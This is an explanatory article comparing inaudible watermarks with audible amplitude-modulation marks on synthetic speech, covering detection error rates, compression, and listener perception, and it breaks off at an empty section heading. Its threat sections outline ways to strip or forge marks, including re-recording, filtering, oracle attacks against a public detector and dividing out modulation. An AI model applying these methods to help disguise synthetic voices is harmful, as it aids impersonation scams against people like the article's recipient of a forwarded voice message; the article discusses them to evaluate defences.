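# Audible marks and inaudible watermarks on synthetic speech: which survive removal

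## What is a mark on synthetic speech, and who has to detect it?

Synthetic speech is speech that a computer produces, either by reading text aloud or by turning one person's recorded voice into another's. Because it can now pass for a recording of a real person, developers and lawmakers have looked for ways to mark it. A mark is something the maker adds to the speech to show where it came from.

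A perceptible mark is a change or addition that a listener can hear and take as a sign that the speech is synthetic. Examples include a spoken disclaimer that the voice is artificial and the robotic rasp that comes from making a voice's strength rise and fall at a regular rate. An inaudible watermark is a signal hidden in the audio that listeners should not notice but that matching detection software can find. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), makes the same distinction between perceptible and imperceptible watermarks. Most of the technical work concerns the hidden kind. *Watermarking for AI Content Detection* (Cao, 2025), a survey covering text, images and sound, calls overt marks "impractical for text and audio" in passing.

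A listener can detect a perceptible mark on synthetic speech by ear, provided she knows what the mark means, but someone has to run a detector to find an inaudible watermark. Who can run it depends on who has access to the audio. Suppose someone generates a voice message in a copy of another man's voice and sends it to a woman on WhatsApp, who forwards it to her sister. According to Meta's *New Voice Message Features on WhatsApp* (2022), people send 7 billion voice messages a day on the app, all with end-to-end encryption. Only the phones at either end can decode the sound, so the company can't scan it on its servers. The detector would have to run on the sister's phone, or she would have to become suspicious and upload the clip to a checking service. On a public video site, the operator holds the audio and can scan every upload.

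### Sound, and what compression does to it

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a waveform, a curve of signal strength over time. A phone stores that curve as a list of numbers, commonly 16,000 or more for each second of speech.

Frequency is the number of times a vibration repeats per second, measured in hertz. An adult's vocal folds usually vibrate at around 100 to 200 hertz, while much of the hiss of an "s" lies above 4,000 hertz. Any waveform is a sum of vibrations at different frequencies, so engineers can edit a sound one band of frequencies at a time.

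The envelope is the slow rise and fall of a sound's strength. In speech it roughly follows the syllables, which come a few per second, while the waveform inside it oscillates hundreds or thousands of times per second.

Lossy compression shrinks an audio file by discarding detail that listeners are unlikely to miss. A codec, such as MP3, AAC or Opus, is a program that compresses the file and later rebuilds a waveform from what remains. The rebuilt speech sounds much like the original, but almost every number in the waveform has changed. Compression may therefore discard an inaudible watermark, which consists of detail that listeners don't miss. By the same reasoning, a codec should preserve an audible mark, though this is a prediction based on what codecs are designed to do, not a measurement.

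### Marking, detection and identification

*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-generated Audio Content*, a study for the European Commission by Serra, Araz and colleagues (2026), distinguishes between marking, detection and identification. In marking, the maker of the speech embeds or attaches information indicating that the speech is AI-generated. Detection means checking a recording for such a mark. Identification is forensic work that doesn't require a mark. The analyst looks for traces that a speech generator leaves by accident and infers from them that a machine made the sound.

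The main attraction of identification is that it needs no cooperation from the maker. Young and colleagues point out that malicious content from open-source models will not carry disclosures. Someone who runs a generator on their own computer can skip the marking step, which leaves an investigator with only accidental traces.

Those traces are faint, though, and compression damages them. In *A Comparative Study on Proactive and Passive Detection of Deepfake Speech*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested two forensic detectors, AASIST and SSL-AASIST, on a standard collection of real and fake speech. They measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where a detector accepts fake speech as often as it rejects real speech. Guessing would give 50%. The two detectors' rates were 0.83% and 0.23% on untouched recordings, and 36% and 28% after compression with Opus. They picked the strength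 of compression at random for each clip, and the harshest settings go well beyond what a messaging app would apply, so these figures probably overstate the damage in the sister's case. There is little doubt that compression makes detection worse, however. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (2025) reports that it impaired forensic detectors significantly even where the audio still sounded good.

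A deliberate mark does not always work better than forensic detection. Wu and colleagues tested two inaudible watermarks and two forensic detectors under the same Opus compression. One watermark did better than both detectors, and the other did worse than both.

Finding a mark is evidence that the speech is synthetic, but finding none is weak evidence either way because, as Serra and colleagues note, a remover may have erased the watermark or there may never have been one.

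### Why a label in the file is not enough

The obvious place to write "made by AI" is the file's metadata, the information stored with the sound, such as a title or a date. The best-developed scheme comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). C2PA (2025) defines provenance as the facts about the history of a piece of digital content. Under its standard, the company that generates the speech attaches a record of that history and signs it cryptographically. The signature depends on a number computed from the file's contents, so any later change to the sound or the record invalidates the signature.

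This makes tampering easy to spot, but it also makes the label fragile. Compression, added noise and format conversion all change the underlying bytes, and Serra and colleagues conclude that any such standard processing removes the mark. Some social media sites also strip metadata during upload, according to Young and colleagues. Messaging apps alter files too. Risemberg, Grigoras and Smith (2021), in *File Structure Analysis of Media Files Transmitted and Received Over WhatsApp*, sent hundreds of image and audio files through WhatsApp and found that the app had applied its own compression to the audio. A forensic examiner might learn from this that the sister's clip had passed through WhatsApp, but not what had made it. If she plays the message through a loudspeaker and records it on a second phone, the new file has no connection to the old label.

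A mark in the sound itself has a chance of surviving because it goes wherever the sound goes. Young and colleagues recommend combining a watermark with a signed record. The watermark carries a short reference number, which a checker uses to fetch the full record from a database.

### Presence, messages and error rates

A watermark of that sort has to carry a message. *SoK*, a survey and test of audio watermarks by Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), calls this type multi-bit, because its detector returns a short string of ones and zeros. It calls simpler watermarks zero-bit, because their detectors report only whether a watermark is present. AudioSeal, a watermark from Meta, carries 32 bits, according to Serra and colleagues. That is enough for a reference number but far too little to describe who made the recording and when.

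For a message, the usual measure of damage is the bit error rate, the share of the bits that the detector reads back wrongly:

bit error rate = wrong bits ÷ total bits

The worst practical bit error rate is about 50%, because guessing gets half the bits right. A detector with a rate near 50% has recovered nothing.

Two rates measure how well a detector detects whether a clip is marked. The true positive rate is the share of marked clips that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unmarked clips that it flags. Most detectors compute a score for each clip and flag those that score above a threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both rates.

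When most speech is human, even a detector with a false positive rate of 1% can flag more human messages than synthetic ones. Suppose 100,000 voice messages include 100 synthetic ones, all marked, and a detector has a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. It would correctly flag about 99 synthetic messages and wrongly flag about 999 human ones.

| | Messages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
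| Synthetic and marked | 100 | 99 |
| Human and unmarked | 99,900 | 999 |

Of the 1,098 messages that the detector flags, 91% come from people. If a share p of all clips carries the mark, and the detector has a true positive rate T and a false positive rate F, the share of flags that are correct is pT ÷ (pT + (1 − p)F). When p is small, this share depends mostly on F. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would leave about 10 wrong flags and 99 right ones, a usable result for a hundred thousand messages. At WhatsApp's 2022 volume, the same rate would still mean some 700,000 wrongly flagged messages a day.

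A detector that tolerates more bit errors also produces more false positives. Suppose the message has 16 bits, as in the experiments of Wu and colleagues. On unmarked speech, each bit from an idealised detector is roughly a coin toss, so the chance that all 16 match a particular message is 1 in 65,536. Compression will flip some bits of a genuine mark, however, and a detector that requires a perfect match will then miss it. If the detector accepts up to two wrong bits, a bit error rate of 12.5%, then 1 + 16 + 120 = 137 different strings count as a match, and the chance of an accidental match rises to about 1 in 480. A 32-bit message with the same tolerance, four wrong bits, lowers it to about 1 in 100,000. Real detectors may output some strings more often than others on unmarked speech, so developers need to measure the false positive rate on human recordings instead of relying on this arithmetic.

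Listeners make the same two kinds of mistake. The sister may miss a perceptible mark, or she may take a hoarse voice or a bad connection for one.

### Three threats, and forgery

How well a mark needs to survive depends on what happens to the audio, and on whether anyone wants the mark gone.

**Ordinary processing** alters a signal without hostile intent. In *The Complexities of Watermarking Audio Speech Signals*, written for the voice-security company Pindrop, Gaubitch (2024) lists the effects of a normal speech channel: a lower sampling rate, added noise and echo, compression and lost data packets. He calls these "non-deliberate attacks" and says a watermark must at least survive them. The forwarded message goes through several of them before the sister plays it.

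Wen and colleagues study **removal without knowledge of the method**. Their attacker doesn't know how the watermark works and cannot query its detector. He has some marked recordings, perhaps a few unmarked ones, and ordinary audio skills. He may filter the sound, re-record it from a loudspeaker, or train a voice model on the samples and use it to generate fresh speech. He wants to make the watermark's message unreadable while keeping the sound close to the original, since anyone can destroy a mark by destroying the speech. He can still degrade the audio considerably because, as Gaubitch observes, people can follow the words and recognise the speaker through heavy noise and reverberation. A fraudster imitating a relative on a bad line may not care much about fidelity.

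**Removal with knowledge of the method** is harder to defend against, though there is some disagreement about how common it will be. *AWARE* (2025), which presents its own watermark, assumes that attackers cannot see inside the detector, on the grounds that real systems operate as closed modules. That may well be true of a company's private watermark, but AudioSeal's code is public, and Serra and colleagues warn that openness exposes a watermark to attacks designed specifically against it. Secret code is only a partial defence once the public can use the detector, because an attacker can keep making slight changes to a marked clip and resubmitting it until the detector no longer finds the mark. Young and colleagues call this an oracle attack and advise developers to use several watermarks or unique keys before opening a detector to the public. A service that let the sister check the message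 could therefore also help its sender remove the mark.

Anyone who can hear a mark knows what to remove and can check by ear whether the removal worked. Young and colleagues say that perceptible marks are easy to remove, but they cite only visible watermarks on images and video. Cutting a spoken disclaimer off the front of a recording is no harder than cropping out a logo. It is less clear whether a mark that runs through the whole voice is as easy to remove.

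Forgery, the opposite of removal, is putting a mark on speech that should not carry it. A politician who regrets a genuine recording could circulate a copy with an AI mark added and claim that the recording was fake. A forger might also put one company's watermark on speech from another company's generator. Forging an audible mark can take as little as an audio editor and a few minutes. To forge an inaudible watermark, the forger needs the embedding method or has to extract the hidden pattern from one recording and insert it into another, which Young and colleagues consider difficult but not impossible. A low false positive rate does not protect against forgery of either kind of mark, because the detector or listener has correctly found a mark that is present.

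## How does amplitude modulation mark a voice?

The best-known proposal for an audible mark is to make synthetic voices sound like robots again. Schneier and Raghavan (2025), in *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic*, ask every company that makes talking AIs or robots to pass the voice through a ring modulator, which multiplies a sound by a steady tone. They suggest a standard frequency between 30 and 80 Hz and a minimum amplitude of 20%, and expect the industry to test and settle the exact values.

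Security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Barath Raghavan wanted a mark that works in any language and culture, on a clip as short as one second, without restricting what the AI can say. They chose the ring modulator because it takes little computing power, works in real time, and makes a sound that decades of film and television have taught people to associate with robots. They say it leaves the words intelligible. They had Google's NotebookLM turn their essay into a podcast with two AI hosts, then used a 50-line script written by Anthropic's Claude to modulate the hosts' voices at 30 Hz, once at 25% and once at 40%. They offer the samples as illustrations and report no listening test.

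### What the modulation does to the sound

The mild form of the effect is amplitude modulation, which makes a sound's strength rise and fall at a regular rate:

y(t) = x(t)[1 + m cos(2πft)]

Here x(t) is the original waveform at time t, y(t) is the marked one, f is the modulation rate in hertz, and m is the depth, a number between 0 and 1. The term in brackets varies between 1 − m and 1 + m, f times a second, and the voice's amplitude varies with it. The effect takes one multiplication per audio sample and uses no later samples, so it works on live speech. The formula does not depend on the words or the language. Pauses carry no mark, because y(t) is zero whenever x(t) is zero.

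The same operation also adds new frequencies. A vowel is a sum of harmonics, vibrations at whole multiples of the rate at which the vocal folds open and close. Take a voice at 120 Hz, whose lowest harmonic is A cos(2π·120t), and modulate it at 30 Hz. Because cos a · cos b = ½cos(a − b) + ½cos(a + b), the result is

A cos(2π·120t) + (mA/2) cos(2π·90t) + (mA/2) cos(2π·150t)

Modulating a voice's amplitude at 30 Hz keeps each frequency component and adds two weaker ones, called sidebands, 30 Hz below and above it. Smith (2005), in *Sinusoidal Modulation of Sinusoids*, derives the general rule that sidebands lie at the sum and the difference of the component's frequency and the modulation frequency. The harmonic at 240 Hz gains sidebands at 210 and 270 Hz, and the one at 360 Hz gains them at 330 and 390 Hz.

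At a depth of 0.25, each sideband has an eighth of the amplitude of its harmonic, which puts it about 18 decibels (dB) lower. A ratio of amplitudes in decibels is 20 times its base-10 logarithm, so halving an amplitude lowers it by about 6 dB. Thirty times a second, the level of the voice rises and falls by 20 log₁₀(1.25 ÷ 0.75), or about 4.4 dB. The sidebands hold only about 3% of the marked vowel's energy.

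None of that energy is at 30 Hz, so the mark differs from a 30 Hz hum added to the voice, which a small loudspeaker could not reproduce and a simple filter would remove.

How finely the ear can separate frequencies determines whether a person hears extra tones or a fluctuating voice. According to Smith, two tones sound separate when they are at least a critical bandwidth apart, which over most of the audible range is 15–20% of the frequency, or 300–400 Hz at 2,000 Hz. The two sidebands of a harmonic there are only 60 Hz apart, so the ear merges them with the harmonic and the listener hears its strength flutter. Language Log's *Your tension has been exterminated* (2015) places 30 Hz at the boundary between flutter and fusion, roughly where separate pulses begin to blend into a continuous sound. Fluctuation tens of times a second gives a voice a harsh quality called roughness. Experiments are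 needed to find out how many listeners would notice it at these modulation depths and how soon they would tire of it.

A modulation rate at the upper end of the proposed range can match the pitch of a deep voice. If both are 80 Hz, the sidebands of each harmonic land on its neighbours. The modulation then changes the balance between existing harmonics, and a listener might take the result for a slightly different voice. A rate of 30 Hz largely avoids this, since people rarely speak at such a low pitch.

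### Full ring modulation and the Daleks

Strictly speaking, a ring modulator outputs only the product, x(t) cos(2πft). Sound On Sound's glossary entry *Ring Modulator* describes the output as containing no element of the original signals. In the example, the 120 Hz component vanishes, leaving 90 and 150 Hz at half its amplitude. The sound also pulses twice as fast because, as Smith explains, it swells at both the positive and the negative peaks of the modulating tone, so a 30 Hz tone produces 60 swells a second. Schneier and Raghavan's 25% and 40% make sense only if much of the original voice remains, so they are proposing amplitude modulation, even if the device is called a ring modulator.

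The distinction matters for their main precedent, the Daleks of the BBC series *Doctor Who*. In the 1960s the BBC created the Dalek voice by running an actor's speech through a ring modulator set to around 30 Hz. Brian Hodgson, who did this at the BBC Radiophonic Workshop, had already used the device on a robot butler in a radio play. He told Gardner, in *These Hopeful Machines*, that "intelligibility was quite a problem". For the Daleks, he and his colleagues worked with the actor, Peter Hawkins, to draw out the vowels "so that the modulator had something to bite into".

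One cycle at 30 Hz lasts 33 milliseconds, longer than the burst of a "t", while a vowel held for a third of a second spans ten cycles. With full modulation, a short consonant can therefore fall in a trough and nearly disappear. At a depth of 0.25, the factor multiplying the voice signal never drops below 0.75, and the original harmonics remain far stronger than the frequencies that modulation adds. Schneier and Raghavan's claim about intelligibility is therefore plausible for their mild version, at least for people with good hearing and a decent connection.

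Mild modulation keeps the words intelligible, but it also weakens the precedent. Viewers learned to recognise heavy modulation combined with a peculiar delivery. Hodgson recalls that the modulator was a Post Office model with a response that was "all mid-frequency". Viewers might not recognise a robot in a chatty podcast host with a 4 dB flutter. Several commenters on Schneier's blog thought the samples sounded more like a bad connection.

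### What "25%" means

Schneier and Raghavan give percentages without a formula, and there are at least two natural ways to read them. One takes 25% as the depth, m = 0.25. The other takes it as the setting of a mix control, common in audio software, which blends processed ("wet") sound with untouched ("dry") sound. A mix of 25% wet and 75% dry gives

y(t) = 0.75x(t) + 0.25x(t) cos(2πft) = 0.75x(t)[1 + 0.33 cos(2πft)]

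The factor of 0.75 only turns the volume down. The depth is 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.33, and in general a wet share w gives a depth of w ÷ (1 − w). Cycling '74's *Synthesis Tutorial 3*, written for users of music software, has a depth control that works the same way. A setting of 0.5 already gives the maximum depth, with the strength falling to zero.

| Stated amount | Change in level if it means depth | Depth if it means a wet/dry mix | Change in level if it means a wet/dry mix |
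|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.5 dB | 0.25 | 4.4 dB |
| 25% | 4.4 dB | 0.33 | 6.0 dB |
| 40% | 7.4 dB | 0.67 | 14.0 dB |

At the proposed minimum, the two readings differ by less than 1 dB. At 40%, one produces a moderate flutter, while the other cuts the voice to a fifth of its peak amplitude thirty times a second. A company could also read "25%" as a drop of a quarter from the loudest point, which gives a depth of 0.14 and a change of only 2.5 dB. Any standard would have to state the formula for depth along with the percentage.

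### How software can find the mark

Software can also look for the modulation, using the following detector, which comes directly from the formula. Its performance is a prediction, since nobody seems to have published a test of such a detector.

The software first extracts the envelope, for instance by taking the absolute value of the waveform and averaging it over several milliseconds. It then computes the envelope's spectrum, which shows how much the envelope fluctuates at each rate. In ordinary speech, most of this fluctuation is at the slow rate of the syllables. If the envelope of the unmarked speech is e(t), the envelope of the marked speech is roughly e(t)[1 + m cos(2πft)], so its spectrum should have an additional narrow peak at the modulation rate f, with a height of about m times the average level. For full ring modulation, the software would look for the peak at twice that rate.

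A one-second clip contains 30 cycles of a 30 Hz modulation, and its spectrum can distinguish rates about 1 Hz apart, so the modulation's peak should be well separated from the fluctuations caused by syllables. The clip can begin at any point in the cycle, because the starting point affects only the timing of the fluctuation, not the height of the peak. The software flags the clip if the peak is far enough above the levels at neighbouring rates.

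Detecting the mark requires no secret key, so an app on the sister's phone could check the forwarded voice message without sending it anywhere. The same app would work for every company that followed the standard. But anyone who can measure the rate and depth can also try to divide out the modulation.

An agreed rate would make the detector more reliable. Suppose that at any single rate, unmarked speech produces a convincing peak by chance once in a thousand clips. A detector that checks only 30 Hz then has a false positive rate of 0.1%. If companies may choose any whole number from 30 to 80 Hz, the detector must check 51 rates, and its false positive rate rises to about 5% if false peaks at different rates are independent.

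Some human sounds also fluctuate in this range. In creaky voice, the low rattle at the end of many English sentences, the vocal folds may open only a few tens of times a second, and the tongue in a rolled "r" vibrates at a similar rate. Both are brief and uneven, whereas the mark keeps one exact rate throughout the speech. A detector could use that difference in a long clip, but a single second would provide less evidence.

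The mark carries almost no information beyond its presence. Giving each provider its own modulation rate would distinguish 51 companies, which is less than 6 bits of information, and detectors would again have to search many rates.

### Other ways to make a voice sound artificial

One reader of Schneier's blog found ring-modulated voices grating and suggested making AI voices less expressive instead. Another wanted them monotone, with a clunky rhythm. There is some evidence that listeners would recognize such voices as artificial. *How Voice and Helpfulness Shape Perceptions in Human-Agent Teams* (2023) reports a pre-test of a text-to-speech voice with non-human prosody (rhythm and melody). Listeners rated the voice on a scale from "definitely a machine" to "definitely human" and correctly placed it on the machine side, whichever word the question used for the machine. The pre-test used only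 the robotic voice, so it can't show how often listeners would mistake a flat-sounding human for a machine.

Listeners may often mistake human voices for AI. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 22 people 16 scam-call openings, half recorded by human speakers and half generated by a commercial voice service. For five of the eight human recordings, the most common answer was that the voice was AI. Listeners treated monotone delivery as a sign of a machine, and several of the human recordings were monotone. The study is small, and all its human recordings came from two speakers, but plenty of people speak flatly, especially when reading from a script, so a flat voice would be a mark with a high false positive rate. Flattening a voice also removes the pitch changes that distinguish a question from a statement and, in a tonal language such as Mandarin, one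 word from another.

Audio engineers have more drastic effects to choose from. van Rijn, Mertes and colleagues (2024), in *Giving Robots a Voice*, built a tool for designing robot voices and included five kinds, though not ring modulation:

- A vocoder imposes the changing shape of speech on a tone of fixed frequency, which makes the voice monotone and mechanical.
- Pitch layering adds two copies of the voice, one five semitones higher and one five semitones lower, which obscures the intonation.
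- Phase damage scrambles the timing relations between frequencies, as older speech synthesisers did by accident.
- A time shift blends the voice with a copy delayed by a few milliseconds.
- A flanger does the same with a delay that slowly varies.

A vocoder or a time shift could run through a whole recording, as amplitude modulation does. A vocoder is probably the least likely to pass for a human voice, and software could recognise its fixed pitch, but it removes the speaker's own intonation. Adding a time-shifted copy changes the voice less, but a nearby wall also reflects a delayed copy, so listeners and detectors could mistake an echoing room for a mark. Amplitude modulation at a moderate depth keeps the speaker's pitch and leaves a regular pattern that rooms don't produce.

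With any of these effects, a company may find it hard to make its assistant sound both robotic and pleasant. When van Rijn and colleagues asked 245 people to rate the finished voices, the ratings for "robotic" and "mechanical" clustered with those for "creepy" and "unpleasant". Each voice combined a particular speaker, speed and effect, so the result doesn't show that any one effect was the cause.

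### Will anyone who matters use it?

Several of Schneier's readers objected that criminals will skip the modulator. One compared the proposal to the "evil bit", a 2003 April Fools' joke in which malicious internet traffic would carry a flag marking it as malicious. Schneier and Raghavan had already conceded in the essay that they do not expect scammers to comply. They say the same is true of every security standard, and argue that most AI speech will come from the popular voice services of major companies.

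The study by Bhatti and colleagues gives the reply some support. They made their scam calls with Play.ht, an ordinary commercial service, and for six of the eight the most common answer was "human". If Play.ht had modulated everything it produced, all eight calls would have carried the mark unless the caller removed it. *VoxWatermark* (2026), a benchmark for hidden watermarks, describes perceptible marks as easier to remove. A careless scammer might still leave the mark in, but a careful one can avoid it altogether by using an open-source generator.

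Another commenter raised a more serious worry, that marking honest companies' synthetic voices would leave people more vulnerable to criminals. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 calls use a synthetic voice, and 20 of those are scams whose makers avoid the mark. Before the standard, a natural-sounding caller has a 30% chance of being synthetic and a 2% chance of being one of these scams. After it, the 280 synthetic calls from honest companies buzz, which leaves 720 natural-sounding calls. The only synthetic voices among them are the 20 scams, so both chances are now 2.8%. People who reason that a natural-sounding voice is probably human will be right more often than before, and they will be worse off only if they also conclude that the call is safe.

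## Do listeners notice the modulation, and what does it cost them?

That argument assumes people will hear the modulation and know what it means. They might hear nothing unusual, or hear a flaw and blame the phone. Even people who recognise the mark may find it too unpleasant in an assistant they talk to every day. Hearing researchers have studied amplitude modulation for decades, mostly for other purposes, and some of their experiments used the rates and depths in the proposal.

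### Hearing the modulation

The standard experiment uses noise instead of speech. Viemeister (1979), in *Temporal modulation transfer functions based upon modulation thresholds*, modulated wideband noise, a steady hiss with a broad range of frequencies, and measured the smallest modulation depth listeners could detect at each rate. *PsyAcoustX*, a paper on software for hearing experiments, explains that noise is used because modulating it leaves its long-term spectrum unchanged and produces no audible sidebands, so listeners have to detect the fluctuation itself.

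Viemeister found that faster modulation has to be deeper before listeners detect it. In his model, the ear smooths the envelope with a low-pass filter, which weakens fast fluctuations more than slow ones. The filter has a time constant of 2.5 milliseconds, so its cutoff is 1 ÷ (2π × 0.0025), or about 64 Hz. It weakens a 30 Hz fluctuation by less than 1 dB and an 80 Hz one by about 4 dB. The detection thresholds did not depend on the overall level of the sound unless it was very faint, so the phone's volume setting should make little difference to whether the sister hears the mark.

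Hearing researchers usually express a threshold in decibels, as 20 log₁₀ m, where m is the modulation depth. Full modulation is 0 dB, and shallower modulation gives a more negative number. *Temporal Processing and Speech Perception in Noise by Listeners with Auditory Neuropathy* reports an average threshold of −21 dB for people with normal hearing, at rates from 2 to 16 Hz. That is a depth of 10^(−21/20), or about 9%. The proposed minimum depth of 20% is −14 dB.

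Applying Viemeister's filter to this −21 dB threshold gives a rough estimate for the proposed rates:

| Modulation rate | Estimated smallest detectable depth, in noise | How far a 20% depth exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 Hz | 10% | 6 dB |
| 40 Hz | 11% | 6 dB |
| 60 Hz | 12% | 4 dB |
| 80 Hz | 14% | 3 dB |

The estimate combines two experiments with different listeners and equipment, so it could easily be off by a few percentage points. *PsyAcoustX* gives a typical cutoff of about 100 Hz, which would lower the 80 Hz figure to 11%. With either cutoff, an attentive listener should hear 20% modulation in noise, and 40% should be obvious.

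This assumes that "20%" means a modulation depth (m) of 0.20. If a company took it to mean a 20% drop from the loudest point, m would be only 0.11, which is barely detectable at 30 Hz and, according to the table, undetectable at 80 Hz.

Listeners also miss modulation at the threshold depth some of the time. Schoof and Rosen (2014), in *The role of auditory and cognitive factors in understanding speech in noise*, tested 19 younger and 19 older adults with near-normal hearing. They played three half-second bursts of noise and asked which one was modulated. For rates up to 80 Hz, they started at −8 dB (40%), the strongest modulation in the test. They then adjusted the depth based on the listener's answers to find the point at which the listener chose correctly 79% of the time. Guessing alone gives the right answer a third of the time, so a score of 79% means the listener heard the modulation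 in only about 69% of trials.

Schoof and Rosen's listeners wore headphones in a soundproof booth and knew that one burst in every three was modulated. The sister hears a single message, with nothing to compare it to and perhaps with traffic noise in the background. For a mark to be useful to her, its modulation has to be well above the laboratory threshold, though nobody seems to have measured how far above. Age alone may not make the mark harder to hear, since the older group, aged 60 to 72, showed no decline on the tests of modulation and timing, but hearing loss still could.

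### Why speech may hide the mark

Speech already fluctuates, which could make added modulation harder to hear. Its loudness typically changes four or five times a second, according to the science news service Inside Science. The vocal folds add a much faster fluctuation. *Association of Auditory Steady State Responses with Perception of Temporal Modulations* notes that frequency bands containing the higher harmonics of speech are modulated at the voice's fundamental frequency, the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate.

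Modulation masking occurs when one fluctuation in a sound makes another harder to detect. *Informational masking in the modulation domain* describes the typical experiment, in which a listener tries to detect a target modulation in a sound that is also modulated at a second rate, with a fixed depth. Listeners need the target to be deepest when the two rates are close, and the effect fades gradually as the rates move apart. The usual explanation is that the auditory system has a set of channels, each tuned to a range of modulation rates, so a fluctuation interferes mainly with others in the same channel.

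If speech works the same way, it should mask a 30 Hz mark relatively little, because syllables fluctuate at about a seventh of that rate and a voice with a pitch of 120 Hz fluctuates at four times that rate. A deep voice should mask an 80 Hz mark more strongly, because its pitch is close to 80 Hz.

The table suggests that a 20% mark would become inaudible if masking by speech doubled the smallest detectable depth at 30 Hz, or raised it by about 40% at 80 Hz. These predictions come from experiments on noise. Testing them would require measuring the smallest detectable depth on running speech from several speakers with different pitches, and no such measurements appear to exist for this range of rates.

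### Taking the sound for a machine

Many readers who commented on the samples at Schneier on Security heard the modulation but disagreed about what it sounded like. One called the voices "over-compressed", like a low-quality audiobook, and said they did not suggest robots at all. Another was reminded of a Teams call just before the line drops. A third answered with the Daleks' catchphrase, "EX-TERM-I-NATE!", but added that the voices seemed to be underwater.

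These comments are anecdotes from readers who chose to respond, knew the voices had been processed and were not comparing the samples with a real bad connection. But some of them heard a bad connection even though they had just read an essay explaining that this sound means "robot". The sister, who has read no such essay, has even less reason to think of a machine.

The confusion may have a physical cause. Speech codecs for phone and internet calls commonly process sound in 20-millisecond blocks, or 50 a second. When blocks go missing or the decoder rebuilds them badly, the voice can change abruptly at the block boundaries. Some of that disturbance will fluctuate at rates within the proposed 30 to 80 Hz range, so people may have learned from years of bad calls that a fluttering voice means a weak signal. If this conjecture is right, 50 Hz would be a poor choice for a standard.

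Controlled studies have not settled how often listeners would take a voice with a 30 Hz flutter for a machine. Van Rijn and colleagues did not test ring modulation, and Bhatti and colleagues did not add an audible mark to any of their recordings.

In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could play people four kinds of clip without mentioning any mark: clear human speech, human speech over a poor connection, unmarked synthetic speech and modulated synthetic speech. They would ask who or what was speaking and calculate the listeners' true and false positive rates, as they would for a detector. The poor-connection clips are essential, because without them listeners could score well by calling anything distorted a machine.

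The first results might well be bad, since the mark would be new to everyone. Schneier and Raghavan expect that people "will catch on quickly", and people do learn the meaning of arbitrary sounds, such as the engaged tone on a telephone. Repeating the experiment after participants had used a modulated assistant for a few weeks would show whether they had learned the mark. They would have to learn both to associate it with AI and to distinguish it from a bad line. The mark's regularity makes it easy for software to find but may not help listeners much, because they can't count thirty pulses a second.

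### Roughness and aversion

*Rough is salient* (Arnal and Gonçalves, 2025), a review of research on harsh-sounding voices, traces the idea of roughness to the nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, who used it for the sensation of two tones close together in pitch. The combined sound of two such tones rises and falls in strength at a rate equal to the difference between their frequencies. Amplitude modulation has the same effect through its sidebands.

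Researchers can measure roughness by asking people to rate it or by calculating it from the recording. The unit for ratings is the asper, the roughness of a 1,000 Hz tone at a moderate level, fully modulated at 70 Hz. For speech and other complex sounds, Arnal and Gonçalves favour a calculation called the modulation power spectrum. It takes a spectrogram, which charts the strength of each frequency over time, and applies a two-dimensional Fourier transform to measure how quickly those strengths fluctuate and how they vary across frequencies. Strong fluctuation at rates between 30 and 150 Hz indicates roughness.

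Arnal (2015), in *Human Screams Occupy a Privileged Niche in the Communication Soundscape*, recorded volunteers screaming and used this calculation to compare screams with other sounds. The screams clustered in the 30 to 150 Hz range. Artificial alarms were also rough, while normally spoken English, French and Mandarin had little roughness. In listening tests, roughness made sounds easier to detect, and brain scans showed that it engaged structures below the cortex that help people appraise danger quickly.

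All the suggested rates lie in a range that ordinary speech largely doesn't use, so the mark should stand out. But people and alarm designers already use that range to signal that something is wrong. The association is not absolute, since *Neurocognitive processing efficiency for discriminating human non-alarm rather than alarm scream calls* distinguishes six types of scream, some of them positive. Mild modulation also lacks the loudness and high pitch of a scream, so a marked assistant may well sound harsh but is unlikely to sound like someone in danger.

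The best evidence on how unpleasant different rates are comes from *The rough sound of salience enhances aversion through neural synchronisation* (Arnal, Kleinschmidt and colleagues, 2019). Sixteen people listened to one-second trains of clicks, at rates from 10 to 250 clicks a second, and rated each train from 1 ("tolerable") to 5 ("unbearable"). Aversion rose to a peak at 40 Hz, then declined gradually until about 130 Hz, around the rate at which the clicks fused into a continuous tone. The trains between 40 and 80 Hz were particularly unpleasant. Twelve other people heard the same sounds more quietly and found them less unpleasant overall, but the pattern was nearly the same.

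The team then recorded from electrodes inside the brains of 11 patients with epilepsy. Click rates that people disliked more tended to produce stronger brain activity in time with the clicks, and the response spread well beyond the hearing areas to regions including the hippocampus and the insula. The correlation was moderate, so it supports but does not prove that synchronised activity contributes to the unpleasantness.

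The proposed range of 30 to 80 Hz thus overlaps almost entirely with the most unpleasant rates. One of Schneier's readers heard "a very deep rumble", found the samples painful on headphones, and asked about using a higher frequency with a smaller amplitude. On this evidence, the smaller amplitude should help, but raising the rate from 30 Hz to between 40 and 80 Hz would probably make the sound more unpleasant.

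Clicks are an extreme case, however, because they have silence between them. A voice modulated at a depth of 20% never falls below four-fifths of its original amplitude. Arnal and Gonçalves report that the harshness of a sound grows with the power of its modulation. That power is proportional to the square of the depth, so modulation of 20% has 4% of the power of full modulation, and modulation of 40% has 16%. Mild modulation should therefore be much less unpleasant than the clicks, although nobody knows how much more comfortable a given reduction in power makes a sound. The fourfold increase in power from 20% to 40% is a reason to use no more depth than listeners need.

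How long people listen may matter more than how the first few seconds sound. Arnal and Gonçalves describe rough sounds as almost impossible to ignore and suggest that people don't get used to them because the brain gives them priority. Their evidence comes mainly from screams, alarms and strongly modulated sounds, so it may not apply to a gentle flutter. If it does, a user would still notice the mark an hour into an audiobook. In a suspicious ten-second voice message, being hard to ignore would be an advantage. A company could spare its users by modulating only the opening of each reply, but then a clip cut from the middle would carry no mark.

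### Understanding the words

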